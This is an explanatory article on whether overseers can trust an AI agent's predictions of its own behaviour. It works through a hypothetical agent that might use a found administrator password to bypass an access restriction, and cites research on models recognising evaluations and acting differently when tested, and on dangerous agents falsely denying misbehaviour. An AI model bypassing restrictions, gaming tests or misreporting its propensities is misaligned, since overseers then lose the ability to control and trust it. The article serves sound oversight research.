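# How much weight to give an AI model's predictions of its own behaviour in oversight decisions

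## What a model's prediction of its own behaviour is, and why an overseer would ask for one

A self-prediction is a statement an AI model makes beforehand about what it would do in a described situation. The models here are large language models, programs that learn from text and produce text. A developer can also turn one into an AI agent by connecting it to tools that let it run commands, edit files or use websites. An overseer is a person or team that decides whether to release an AI system, what it may do, or how closely to supervise it. Asking for a self-prediction takes an overseer a few seconds, but researchers disagree about how much the answer is worth as evidence.

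Suppose a company wants an AI agent to move its archive to new storage servers over a weekend, unsupervised. The job will take about four thousand commands. The overseer worries that the agent will bypass an access restriction if one blocks it from a folder it has to copy. It should instead stop and leave a note for Monday, but an old script on the same server contains an administrator's password that would let it get past the restriction and finish. She has never tested the agent on a job like this, so she asks whether it would bypass a restriction that blocked the task if nobody could approve an exception. The agent says it would not, and she has to decide by Friday evening whether to let the job run unattended.

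The case is hypothetical, but developers have been in similar positions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. During limited internal use, the company saw failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. It paused access, built new evaluations and monitoring based on those failures, and then restored limited access.

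### What tests leave out

The obvious alternative to asking a model for a prediction is to stage the situation and watch what it does. This is often practical for a chatbot, because replaying a conversation requires little more than its text. OpenAI replays past conversations using a model it has not yet released, and it analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 to see how well the method forecasts behaviour after release. To replay an agent's maintenance job, an overseer would also have to reproduce the servers, the file permissions, the stray password and a believable response to every command the agent tries.

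Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran into this problem in *Strangers to Themselves*, a study of nine behavioural evaluations. One evaluation gives an agent access to a forbidden tool and puts it under mounting pressure, and each run takes so long that they capped the set at fifty scenarios by default. In another, the model plays an airline's agent whose customers demand things the airline's policy forbids. Each episode lasts at most forty steps, while the weekend job is a hundred times as long.

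Even a well-staged test covers only one situation. People can call a car safe after a few tests because it will behave much the same on other roads. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that we can't assume this of an AI agent, and that a few strong deviations can change the verdict on a property like safety. The overseer could test how an agent responds to a locked folder and still learn little about how it would respond to an expired certificate or a stray message that seems to grant permission.

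Another defect of tests is that the model may notice them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as the capability to tell an evaluation from deployment (ordinary use). It separates this capability from any tendency to act on it, and notes that awareness can distort results in both directions. A model may behave well because it thinks it is being tested, or badly because it has worked out that actions in a simulation have no consequences. An agent that spots a fake server might leave the password alone to impress the examiner, or use it because nothing is at stake.

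A tester cannot count on a model to mention that it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that the newer version identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, against 12.5% for the older one, but raised the subject unprompted less often (2.3% against 11.0%). The developers of a model named Beam monitor unprompted remarks of this kind, but *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that the absence of such remarks is not evidence that the model is unaware. Internal measurements support this. For *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of six models, and it could separate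 test prompts from deployment prompts in all six.

How much damage this does is less clear. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. The evaluator's concern and this finding could both be right, since Knecht and colleagues looked only at suspicions the models stated. Asking the agent what it would do doesn't avoid the problem, because a question about bypassing access restrictions looks much like a safety test.

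### What counts as a self-prediction

Overseers put many questions to models about the models' own conduct, and each kind of answer needs its own check.

| Kind of statement | Example from the weekend job | What would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-prediction | "If a restriction blocked the task, I would stop." | Putting the agent in that situation |
| Explanation of a past answer | "I skipped that folder because it looked empty." | Changing the folder and repeating the run |
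| Confession | "I used the administrator's password on Saturday." | The server's log |
| Estimate of ability | "I could get past that restriction." | Letting the agent try on an isolated copy |
| Promise | "I will use only the passwords you give me." | Whether the agent keeps it |

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of question about a model's behaviour by their place in the conversation. Prospective questions come after the user's message but before the model's reply, and retrospective questions come after the reply. Explanations and confessions are retrospective, so the model can draw on a finished transcript, which anyone else can also reread. A model predicting its own behaviour has no such transcript. Success at one kind is therefore weak evidence of success at the other. This matters for interpreting the paper's experiments because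 the model was trained on both kinds of question, but the oversight evaluations, which cover behaviours such as lying and cheating on coding tasks, use retrospective questions.

Predicting what a model would do also differs from estimating what it can do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young contrast capabilities with propensities, giving the example of a model that can explain how to make a bioweapon but refrains. The weekend agent can almost certainly use a password that it finds in a script, but the overseer wants to know whether it would. Estimates of ability can also require knowledge of the right answers. Blandfort and Pawar point out that a model predicting its own exam score has to work out the correct answers as well as its own replies. The overseer can ignore this complication, because the agent either issues a forbidden command or does not.

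A model's prediction of its own behaviour is easy to confuse with a promise because the wording is similar. A promise is supposed to bind whoever makes it, whereas a prediction is only accurate or inaccurate. People can rely on each other's promises because the person who made the promise remembers it and has something to lose by breaking it. A language model without added memory keeps nothing from one session to the next, so an agent in a new session has no record of an earlier prediction unless someone supplies it. An overseer who supplies it is in effect giving the agent an instruction, and may change the behaviour she was asking about.

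### What "I would not" might mean

If the agent's reply is a forecast, it rests on two assumptions that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young set out: that the model has reliable information about how it would act in the described situation, and that it reliably conveys this information when asked. Either assumption can fail without the other. An agent may lack reliable information about what it would do twenty hours into a job, or it may have the information but give a more welcome answer.

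The reply could also be a commitment, with the weakness just described, or the model could be repeating a policy it learned in training. Developers train models to give answers that raters approve of, and "I would not bypass a security control" is such an answer. The reply is still informative if the same policy governs the agent's actions. That requires the model to treat a description of a situation much as it would treat the situation itself. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the view that models do this the direct interpretation, and they think it is probably wrong.

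In the questionnaire version of their illustration, a model reads in a short text that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is then asked whether it will. In the agent's version, the same facts are scattered through a workspace containing chat messages about lunch, a fire-safety policy, an email about an upgrade and a list of files, and nobody states the choice. The overseer's question likewise gives the agent the phrase "bypass an access restriction", while on Saturday the agent would see one "permission denied" among thousands of lines, and a password that may look like part of the job. Her description also fits many ways the weekend could go. A good forecaster would answer with a probability that takes all of them into account, and a flat "no" is at best a rounding of that probability.

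On any of these readings, she can learn something from the reply only if an agent that would bypass the restriction is less likely to give it than one that would not.

### Asking in one place and running in another

Researchers check a model's self-predictions by describing a situation to it and recording what it predicts it will do. They then put the model in that situation in a separate session and compare its behaviour with the prediction. They usually run this second step several times because a model's output varies from run to run. The second session contains neither the question nor the model's answer, because a model that could see its own prediction might act to match it.

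*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites early tests of this kind by Laine and colleagues and by Binder and colleagues, in which models predicted their own outputs to hypothetical prompts, sometimes details as small as the second character of a reply. The same paper distinguishes self-modelling, which is predicting one's own outputs correctly, from introspection, which would involve explicit awareness of one's own processing. Passing an ask-then-run test shows self-modelling, which is all the overseer needs. The test gives her a track record on situations that can be staged, where she could simply observe the model's behaviour. She may then extend that record, with more or less justification, to situations that nobody can stage, where she has to rely on predictions.

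Such a track record can concern single answers, such as what the agent does on Saturday when given a particular log, or behaviour rates, such as how often it bypasses restrictions across many blocked jobs. Blandfort and Pawar study rates. In their test of sycophancy (giving way to the user's opinion), the model answers twenty exam questions in each of a range of subjects, and the user insists that a different option is correct. The rate for a subject is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons, and the model must predict this rate for each subject.

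They suspect that the difference is fundamental. In their view, a property of one answer is present in the computation that produces the answer, so a model could learn to read it from there. A rate across many contexts exists only as a general policy in the model's weights, and no single computation contains it. This is conjecture, but the difference matters in practice. If the agent bypasses restrictions in 3% of blocked jobs, the prediction "I would not" is right for nearly all of them, yet the chance of at least one bypass in forty independent blocked jobs is about 70%.

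### How researchers score the predictions

Correlation, the main score Blandfort and Pawar use, measures whether higher predictions go with higher measured rates. It runs from −1 to 1. Suppose an agent predicts that it would bypass four kinds of restriction 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% of the time, and the measured rates are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The correlation is 1, so an overseer knows which restriction to guard most closely. But every prediction is far too low, by 22.5 percentage points on average. Because correlation misses this error, Blandfort and Pawar also report the mean absolute error (the average size of the gap) and the signed bias (the average of prediction minus measured rate, here −22.5 points). If an agent answers "never" to all four questions, its predictions don't rank the restrictions, and Blandfort and Pawar score the correlation as zero.

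Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. An agent that gives a 10% chance of a bypass in each of fifty situations is well calibrated if a bypass follows in five of them, but not if it follows in twenty of them. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* rewarded calibration for part of training using the Brier score, which here is the squared gap between the stated probability and the rate estimated from samples. If the estimated rate is 30%, an answer of 20% gets a penalty of 0.01 and an answer of "never" gets 0.09. An agent that gives its overall average rate for every situation is also well calibrated, but its predictions don't help the overseer identify which situations are riskier.

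AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates two groups. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen case with the behaviour gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. For example, an agent might predict its chance of a bypass before each of five runs. In the two runs that ended in a bypass, it had put the chance at 40% and 15%; in the three that did not, at 5%, 10% and 20%. Pairing each bypass run with each of the others gives six pairs, and the bypass run has the higher prediction in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Li and colleagues apply the same measure to evaluation awareness, and the twelve models they tested distinguished tests from deployment with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.89. The measure needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods, but an overseer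 still has to decide how high a stated probability should be before keeping the agent off the job.

### Three views of the answer's weight

One view is that the agent's "I would not" deserves weight of its own because a model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside forecaster (a person, another model or a statistic) lacks even with the same data. Blandfort and Pawar defend a second view, that such an answer is a forecast about AI systems in general, biased in the speaker's favour, and that the overseer could just as well ask what capable agents would do. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* offers the most direct support for a third view, that the overseer should rely only on reports from a model that has been trained to describe its own behaviour accurately and whose reports have been checked against that behaviour.

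## How one self-prediction changes a risk estimate and a decision

The same arithmetic works for all three views, but they differ on which numbers belong in it. The probabilities, correlations and costs given here for the weekend job are invented for illustration.

Suppose that, before asking the agent anything, the overseer puts the chance that it would bypass a restriction at some point in the weekend at 5%. She then asks whether it would. The answer can be an admission (a self-prediction that the model would do the harmful thing) or a denial (a self-prediction that it would not). Suppose also that 90% of the models that would bypass the restriction deny it, as do 99% of the models that would not. The remaining 10% and 1% predict that they would.

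### Bayes' rule and the two answers

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 5% risk is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The rule is then one multiplication:

odds after the answer = odds before the answer × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the answer if the model would misbehave, divided by its probability if the model would not. For a denial, the ratio is 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. This lowers the odds from 0.0526 to 0.0478, and dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds gives a probability of about 4.6%. For an admission, the ratio is 0.10/0.01, or 10. This raises the odds from 0.0526 to 0.526, which is a probability of about 34%.

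A head count gives the same result. Imagine 2,000 agents for which the 5% is exactly right.

| | Deny it | Admit it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would bypass the restriction | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Would not | 1,881 | 19 | 1,900 |
| Total | 1,971 | 29 | 2,000 |

Of the 1,971 agents that predict they would not bypass the restriction, 90 (4.6%) would, compared with 10 (34%) of the 29 that predict they would.

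The denial moves the estimate so little because nearly every agent gives one, including nine in ten of the dangerous ones. Hearing "I would not" lets the overseer rule out only the 10 dangerous agents that would have admitted it. More generally, the average of her two possible revised estimates, weighted by how likely she is to hear each answer, must equal her original 5%. She was 98.6% sure of hearing a denial, so a denial can't move her estimate far from 5%, while an admission, which had a 1.4% chance, can.

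There is also a limit to how much a denial can lower the odds of misbehaviour. Even if every well-behaved model denies that it would misbehave, the likelihood ratio of a denial is no lower than the denial rate among models that would misbehave. If that rate is 90%, a denial cuts the odds by at most a tenth. To halve the odds, about half of the models that would bypass the restriction would have to admit it when asked.

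How much an admission raises the risk estimate depends heavily on the share of harmless agents that say they would bypass the restriction, perhaps because they misread the question. If that share were 5% instead of 1%, the ratio for an admission would fall from 10 to 2, and the risk after an admission would be 9.5%. If it were 0.1%, the ratio would be 100 and the risk 84%. The risk after a denial stays between 4.5% and 4.8% across this range.

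### When the answer repeats what she already knows

Ten denials from one model are not independent, because whatever makes one wrong probably affects the others. The overseer therefore can't lower the risk estimate to 2.0%, as ten independent denials with a ratio of 0.91 each would justify.

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that sources that overlap in this way are worth a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each further source can drop very quickly. In the simplest case, where *n* numerical estimates are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have the same correlation *c*, the estimates are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)c) independent ones. With an error correlation of 0.8, ten estimates are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than 1.25.

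The same problem arises between the agent's answer and the evidence behind the 5%. Suppose she started at 10% and then asked for a generic report, an answer about what capable AI systems in general would do. The answer was that they would stop, and she lowered her estimate to 5%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 0.47. If the agent's own "I would not" comes from the same general picture of how AI assistants behave, she has learned nothing new, and applying 0.47 again would wrongly lower her estimate to 2.4%. She needs the likelihood ratio for "I would not" among agents with the same generic report. If the dangerous agents in that group give that answer as often as the harmless ones, the ratio is 1 and her estimate stays at 5%.

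Added information is what a self-prediction contributes to a forecast after the other available evidence has done its work. For behaviour rates measured over many situations, multiple regression puts a number on it. Three correlations are needed:

- r_o, between the outside forecast and the behaviour
- r_s, between the self-prediction and the behaviour
- ρ (rho), between the outside forecast and the self-prediction

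If the overseer fits the best linear combination of the two forecasts, with every variable rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1, the weight on the self-prediction is:

weight = (r_s − ρ × r_o) / (1 − ρ²)

Wuensch (2013), in *Multiple R2 and Partial Correlation/Regression Coefficients*, explains this weight using two sets of errors. The first set comes from predicting the behaviour from the outside forecast, and the second from predicting the self-prediction from the same forecast. The weight is the slope from regressing the first set on the second. It therefore measures whether the agent's behaviour tends to depart from the outside forecast when its self-prediction does.

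Suppose the outside forecast correlates 0.5 with behaviour and the self-prediction 0.25. What the self-prediction adds then depends on how far the two overlap.

| Correlation between the two forecasts (ρ) | Weight on the self-prediction | Weight on the outside forecast | Correlation of the best combination with behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
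| 0.7 | −0.20 | 0.64 | 0.52 |

At ρ = 0.5 the self-prediction gets no weight, although on its own it predicts behaviour just as well as in the other rows. If the self-prediction were simply a noisy copy of the outside forecast, its correlation with behaviour would be ρ × r_o. Here that product is 0.25, the same as the self-prediction's actual correlation with behaviour. Even a self-prediction that correlates 0.45 with behaviour adds nothing to an outside forecast that correlates 0.6 with behaviour if the two predictions correlate 0.75 with each other.

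So an overseer cannot work out the weight from a study that reports only r_s, the agreement between what models predict and what they do. Blandfort and Pawar also report the partial correlation between the two after controlling for an outside forecast, which is +0.04 for a plain question and +0.12 when the model sees the exact test items. A partial correlation has the same numerator as the regression weight but a different denominator, so the two values can differ. In the ρ = 0.2 row, the partial correlation would be 0.18 and the weight is 0.16.

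Economists have studied this problem for decades, usually with the size of each forecast's errors as the starting point. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, restate the classic solution that Bates and Granger published in 1969 for two forecasts that are right on average. If σ_o and σ_s are the standard deviations of the errors and *c* is the correlation between those errors, the best share for the self-prediction is:

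share = (σ_o² − c × σ_o × σ_s) / (σ_o² + σ_s² − 2c × σ_o × σ_s)

Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points for the outside forecast and 20 for the agent's. If the errors are uncorrelated, the agent's forecast gets 20% of the weight. At a correlation of 0.25 it gets 12.5%. Its weight falls to zero at a correlation of 0.5, the ratio of the two standard deviations, and is negative at higher correlations.

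A negative weight can be useful when two forecasts share most of their errors. Both then tend to miss on the same side, and the gap between them indicates how far to move past the better forecast, away from the worse one. An overseer should hesitate to use negative weights, because Radchenko and colleagues show that weights are very unstable when two forecasts are highly correlated and about equally accurate. A small error in the estimated correlation can then change the weights a great deal. Setting negative weights to zero often gives better forecasts in practice, though zero is rarely the ideal cut-off.

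Positive weights are hard to estimate too. With 50 staged situations, the weight of 0.16 in the ρ = 0.2 row would have a standard error of about 0.13, so the overseer could not tell it from zero. She would need roughly 130 situations for the weight to be twice its standard error. Forecasters have met this difficulty in many cases where a plain average beat weights that should have been better in theory. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) call this the "forecast combination puzzle" in *Forecast combinations*, their review of fifty years of research, and Timmermann (2006), in *Forecast Combinations*, reports that simple schemes which ignore correlations often do better.

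Averaging the agent's answer equally with the outside forecast would make her prediction worse here. The average of the two rescaled forecasts would correlate 0.48 with behaviour at ρ = 0.2 and 0.43 at ρ = 0.5, compared with 0.5 for the outside forecast alone. Wang and colleagues add that how well a simple average performs depends on the accuracy and diversity of the forecasts in it, and that inaccurate forecasts can make the result worse. If she can't estimate how much weight to give the self-prediction, leaving it out is the better default in this example.

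If an agent understates all its rates but ranks the situations correctly, a regression with a constant term can correct the level. Wang and colleagues trace this form of regression to Granger and Ramanathan, who recommended it in 1984 whether or not the original forecasts were biased. The correction requires measured rates, and it doesn't work for an agent that answers "never" every time.

### When an answer should change the decision

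The overseer has to choose between leaving the agent alone and paying someone to supervise it. Suppose that leaving it alone leads to a loss of 100 if it would bypass the restriction, and that supervising it leads to a loss of 5 if it would not. Assume that supervision always works and involves no loss when it is needed. If the probability that the agent would bypass the restriction is *p*, leaving it alone has an expected loss of 100 × *p*, and supervising it has an expected loss of 5 × (1 − *p*). These are equal at *p* = 5/105, or about 4.8%, so the overseer should supervise the agent if the risk is higher than that.

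Doctors face the same choice when deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes a rule that Pauker and Kassirer proposed in 1975. Under this rule, the doctor treats the patient if the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating one who does not. With B = 100 and H = 5, the threshold is the same 4.8%.

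Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting an outcome twice, once in the probability and again in the cost. This mistake is easy to make with the weekend job. If a bypass would cost 400 but a restriction blocks the job on only one weekend in four, the expected cost of leaving a bypass-prone agent alone is 100. That figure already includes the chance of meeting a restriction, so the 5% has to mean "would bypass a restriction if it met one". If the 5% includes that chance instead, the cost should be 400.

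A risk of 5% is just above the threshold, so if the overseer doesn't ask the agent, she will supervise it, at an expected loss of 4.75. If she asks and the agent denies it, her risk estimate falls to 4.6%, just below the threshold, and she should leave the agent unsupervised. If the agent admits it, she should supervise, as she would have without asking. The denial is very weak evidence, and it reverses her decision only because her initial estimate was so close to the threshold.

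The benefit of asking is small too. If the overseer asks all 2,000 agents and follows their answers, 1,971 go unsupervised. Ninety of those bypass the restriction, for a loss of 9,000. The overseer also supervises 19 harmless agents that said they would bypass it, which adds a loss of 95. The total is 9,095, or about 4.55 per agent. Asking reduces the loss by about 0.20 per agent because it ends nearly all the supervision, though it allows 90 bypasses.

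That saving is the value of information, which is the expected cost of the best decision without the answer minus the expected cost of deciding after hearing it. A perfect prediction would save 4.75, because she would supervise only the agents that needed it. The self-prediction saves about 4% of that. By this measure, information that changes beliefs but no decision has no value. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* makes the same point about medical tests, that they are useful only if the result is likely to affect how doctors manage the patient.

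With the likelihood ratios and costs held fixed, the value of asking depends on where she starts.

| Risk before asking | Without an answer | After a denial | After an admission | Saving from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone | 0 |
| 3% | Leave alone | Leave alone | Supervise | 0.25 |
| 5% | Supervise | Leave alone | Supervise | 0.20 |
| 10% | Supervise | Supervise | Supervise | 0 |

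Each answer is equally strong evidence in every row. At a starting risk of 3%, all the value comes from the admission, because a denial would not change her decision. At 5%, it all comes from the denial. Below about 0.5% or above about 5.2%, neither answer changes what she should do. Higher stakes lower both limits. If a bypass cost 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold for supervising would be 0.5%, and at a starting risk of 5% she should supervise whatever the agent told her.

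All this assumes that her numbers are right. Free information can hurt a decision-maker only if she weighs it wrongly. Suppose that models that would bypass the restriction deny that they would 99% of the time, but she believes the figure is 90%. She still leaves the agent alone after a denial. Her expected loss is then about 5.00, compared with 4.75 if she had never asked.

### Grading a forecaster

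When an agent gives probabilities instead of a flat "no", the overseer can compare them with what it did and use the results to recalibrate its later predictions. For example, if the agent bypassed restrictions in 8% of the past situations where it gave a 1% chance of doing so, the overseer can read its next "1%" as 8%, provided there were enough such situations and the new one resembles them.

She also needs to compare forecasters, and can do so with the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It squares the gap between each forecast and what happened (1 for a bypass, 0 for none), rather than the gap between the forecast and an estimated rate, and averages the results. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 20% scores 0.64 if the bypass happens and 0.04 if it does not. The score rewards honest probabilities. If the true chance is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected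 score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster can change only the first term, which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. With a true chance of 30%, an honest "30%" has an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for "never".

When an event is rare, even uninformative forecasts can get excellent raw scores. Among the 2,000 agents, a forecaster who always says "never" scores 0.05, and one who always says 5% scores 0.0475. A forecaster who uses the agents' answers, saying 4.6% after a denial and 34% after an admission, scores 0.0462. The overseer should therefore compare any score with the score from always stating the base rate. Here the answers improve on that score by less than 3%, and she would need about 3,000 trials for the improvement to reach twice its standard error.

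A better Brier score doesn't always mean better decisions. If the true risk is 7% and the agent predicts 3%, the penalty is only 0.0016, but an overseer whose threshold for supervision lies between those values leaves the agent alone when she should have supervised it. If the true risk is 90% and the agent predicts 60%, the penalty is 0.09, but she supervises it either way. She should therefore also check how often a forecaster puts cases on the wrong side of her threshold. The usual interpretation of the score also assumes that a forecaster can't influence the event, but an agent predicting its own actions can.

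### Which numbers an overseer can obtain

Some of the inputs come from records, some from staged trials and some only from judgement.

| Quantity | Where an estimate could come from | What she must still assume |
|---|---|---|
| Costs of a bypass and of supervision | Past incidents and staff hours | That supervision would stop a bypass |
| Risk before asking | Behaviour rates in earlier or staged jobs | That the weekend job resembles them |
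| Correlations r_o, r_s and ρ | Forecasts and behaviour in the same staged situations | That they hold in situations nobody staged |
| How often harmless agents admit | Asking agents that behaved well in trials | That those agents would also behave well outside trials |
| How often dangerous agents deny | Asking agents that misbehaved in trials | That agents whose misbehaviour no trial revealed would answer similarly |

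The last row is the hardest to fill because it depends on trials that end in a bypass. If 5% of trials do, 400 trials yield only 20 cases. If the agent had denied that it would bypass in 18 of them, the observed denial rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 70% to 97%. A rate of 70% would put the risk after a denial at 3.6%, and a rate of 97% would put it at 4.9%. The threshold for leaving the agent alone lies between these two risks. To reduce the standard error to two percentage points, she would need about 225 bypasses, or 4,500 trials.

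More trials would not remove the assumption in that row. An agent that behaves well whenever it recognises a test will count as harmless, and its false denial will be recorded as true. The dangerous agents that trials do expose may also be the least likely to hide anything, whether or not the others hide it on purpose. Both effects would make the measured denial rate among dangerous agents too low, and so make a denial look more reassuring than it is. Blandfort and Pawar found near-constant denial on two of their nine evaluations, and an answer that a model gives in every case has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it does not change the risk estimate.

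The overseer can still work backwards from her decision. With a 5% starting risk and a 4.8% threshold, a denial justifies leaving the agent unsupervised only if dangerous agents deny less than about 94% of the time. If she is unsure of that rate, she should use the average of the possible rates, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If she thinks 90% and 99% are equally likely, the average is 94.5%, so she should supervise the agent.

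## The case for giving self-predictions weight of their own

When an overseer asks an agent what it will do if it reaches a locked folder, the network that answers is the same one that will choose the agent's next command there. An outside forecaster has only examples of the agent's behaviour, and two models can behave identically in every example collected so far but differently on the next job. The agent may therefore have privileged access to information about its future behaviour, in which case an overseer who ignores its prediction loses evidence that no number of examples could replace.

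*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of language models, adds the condition that someone has to elicit such information in the right way. This matters because a system can produce a behaviour without being able to describe it, just as many people who tie their shoelaces every morning could not say which loop goes over the other.

### Testing a model against an outsider

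*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested the argument by measuring whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the same examples of that behaviour. If the examples contained all the information relevant to the prediction, the second model should do just as well, and a more capable one should do better.

Each test starts with an ordinary prompt, such as a request to name the next country after France, Japan and Portugal. In a separate session, the researchers describe that prompt to the model and ask for the second character of the response it would give. They also ask whether its next number in a sequence would be even, or whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking option in a business dilemma. They ask for a property of the response because a model asked for the whole response could ignore the hypothetical and just answer the prompt.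 The model must reply without writing out any reasoning.

The researchers then fine-tuned the finished models, training each one further on a smaller set of about 30,000 hypothetical questions about itself, with the correct answers. The training questions came from six datasets and the test questions from six others, but both sets covered the same properties of the model's responses. For example, a model might be trained to predict the second character of its Wikipedia completions, then tested on predicting the second character of the animals it would name. GPT-4o's accuracy on the new datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

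To compare self-prediction with prediction by an outsider, the study fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same number and mix of questions about Llama 3.1 70B, and Llama on questions about GPT-4o.

| Model whose behaviour was at issue | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o is more capable than Llama, so ability alone can't explain why each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other did. A shortage of training data doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples, still far below Llama's 48.5% on itself. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

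The gap between the two accuracies matters more to an overseer than either accuracy alone. Llama must have been right where GPT-4o was wrong on at least 16.7% of the questions, so someone relying on GPT-4o's predictions would have gained information by also using Llama's. This justifies giving the self-prediction some weight on questions like these. But both models had been trained on up to 30,000 examples of Llama's behaviour, far more than anyone could stage for a maintenance agent.

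### Stated odds and changed behaviour

An overseer who uses a threshold to decide when to supervise a model needs a probability more than a yes or no. Binder and colleagues checked how well models' predictions matched the distribution of their actual answers. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second character of its answer is then "a" 70% of the time. If the model is well calibrated, it will predict "a" about 70% of the time when asked what the second character would be.

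Training had shown the models only their single most likely response to each prompt, so it contained no information about how often they gave each response. It still reduced the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual frequencies from 23.0 percentage points to 8.7 on questions about the second character of an animal's name. Training a model on another model's behaviour reduced the gap only to 21.3. GPT-4o had a similar advantage in predicting itself across several kinds of question. Llama had no clear advantage in predicting whether it would take the wealth-seeking option, which is closer to what an overseer would ask about than spelling is.

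In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, then changed that behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 responses written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The fine-tuning data contained no hypothetical questions. On new prompts where GPT-4o's behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

This would be useful to an overseer whose agent gets an update the day before a job. Her records describe the old version, while the agent's prediction may already reflect the new one. She could not rely on such predictions for long, though. The updated model was still wrong about most of these prompts, and the researchers noticed that fine-tuning on more samples made models lose the ability to predict themselves. Overseers need to recheck how accurately an agent predicts itself after a substantial update.

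### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues propose a mechanism they call self-simulation. The model works out internally what it would say and then computes the requested property. Given the opening "Near the summits of Mount", it might arrive at "Fuji" and then report "u" as the second character. An outsider can do the second step equally well but has to guess the result of the first. They take the calibration results to suggest that a model may simulate a range of possible responses, not just the most likely one. They studied only the models' answers, so the mechanism remains a hypothesis.

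A sceptic could object that a model which predicts its behaviour by simulating its own computation is just answering the original question with an extra step. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that such a model would have privileged access, but deny that this alone shows introspection. The overseer can agree, since she needs only accurate forecasts, whether or not they come from introspection.

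However, she should expect less from self-simulation when the behaviour is long. The models failed to beat a simple guess when asked about a property of a long response, such as the name of a story's main character, the sentiment of a film review or the length of an answer. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model cannot simulate that much text before giving its first word. The agent's conduct twenty hours into a job depends on thousands of earlier commands and on what the servers send back, so a simulation that covers only a few words would not come close to predicting it.

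A defender of self-predictions could reply that the models in the experiment had no chance to think before answering. An agent given time to reason in writing might work through the job step by step, a possibility left for later research. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models overwhelmingly fail to estimate what they would have decided in a different situation. It then lets a model send the altered prompt to a fresh copy of itself and read the reply. This gives the true answer for that prompt, but it is a test rather than a prediction, and using it for the weekend job would again require someone to recreate the servers.

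### Where the advantage disappeared

Before fine-tuning, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as a forecaster who always names the most common response to that type of question, except for GPT-4o, which did slightly better. At that stage, the models also refused about half of the hypothetical questions, and the researchers counted each refusal as an error, so part of the improvement after fine-tuning may come from learning to answer at all. The experiment therefore gives an overseer little reason to trust the self-predictions of an agent that hasn't been trained to make them.

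Even trained models had no advantage on one question much closer to the overseer's concerns. The researchers asked whether a model would change its answer if the user replied "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 76.5% of the time. If the agent's answer about restrictions were as accurate as Llama's predictions, with errors equally common in both directions, a denial would have a likelihood ratio of 0.255/0.745, or about 0.34, and would lower the overseer's 5% risk estimate to 1.8%. A forecast as accurate as GPT-4o's would lower it to 1.6%. The self-prediction is good evidence here, but she could get equally good evidence without asking the agent.

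The agent's answer could still add something to the outside forecast, but the two accuracy figures cannot reveal how far their errors overlap.

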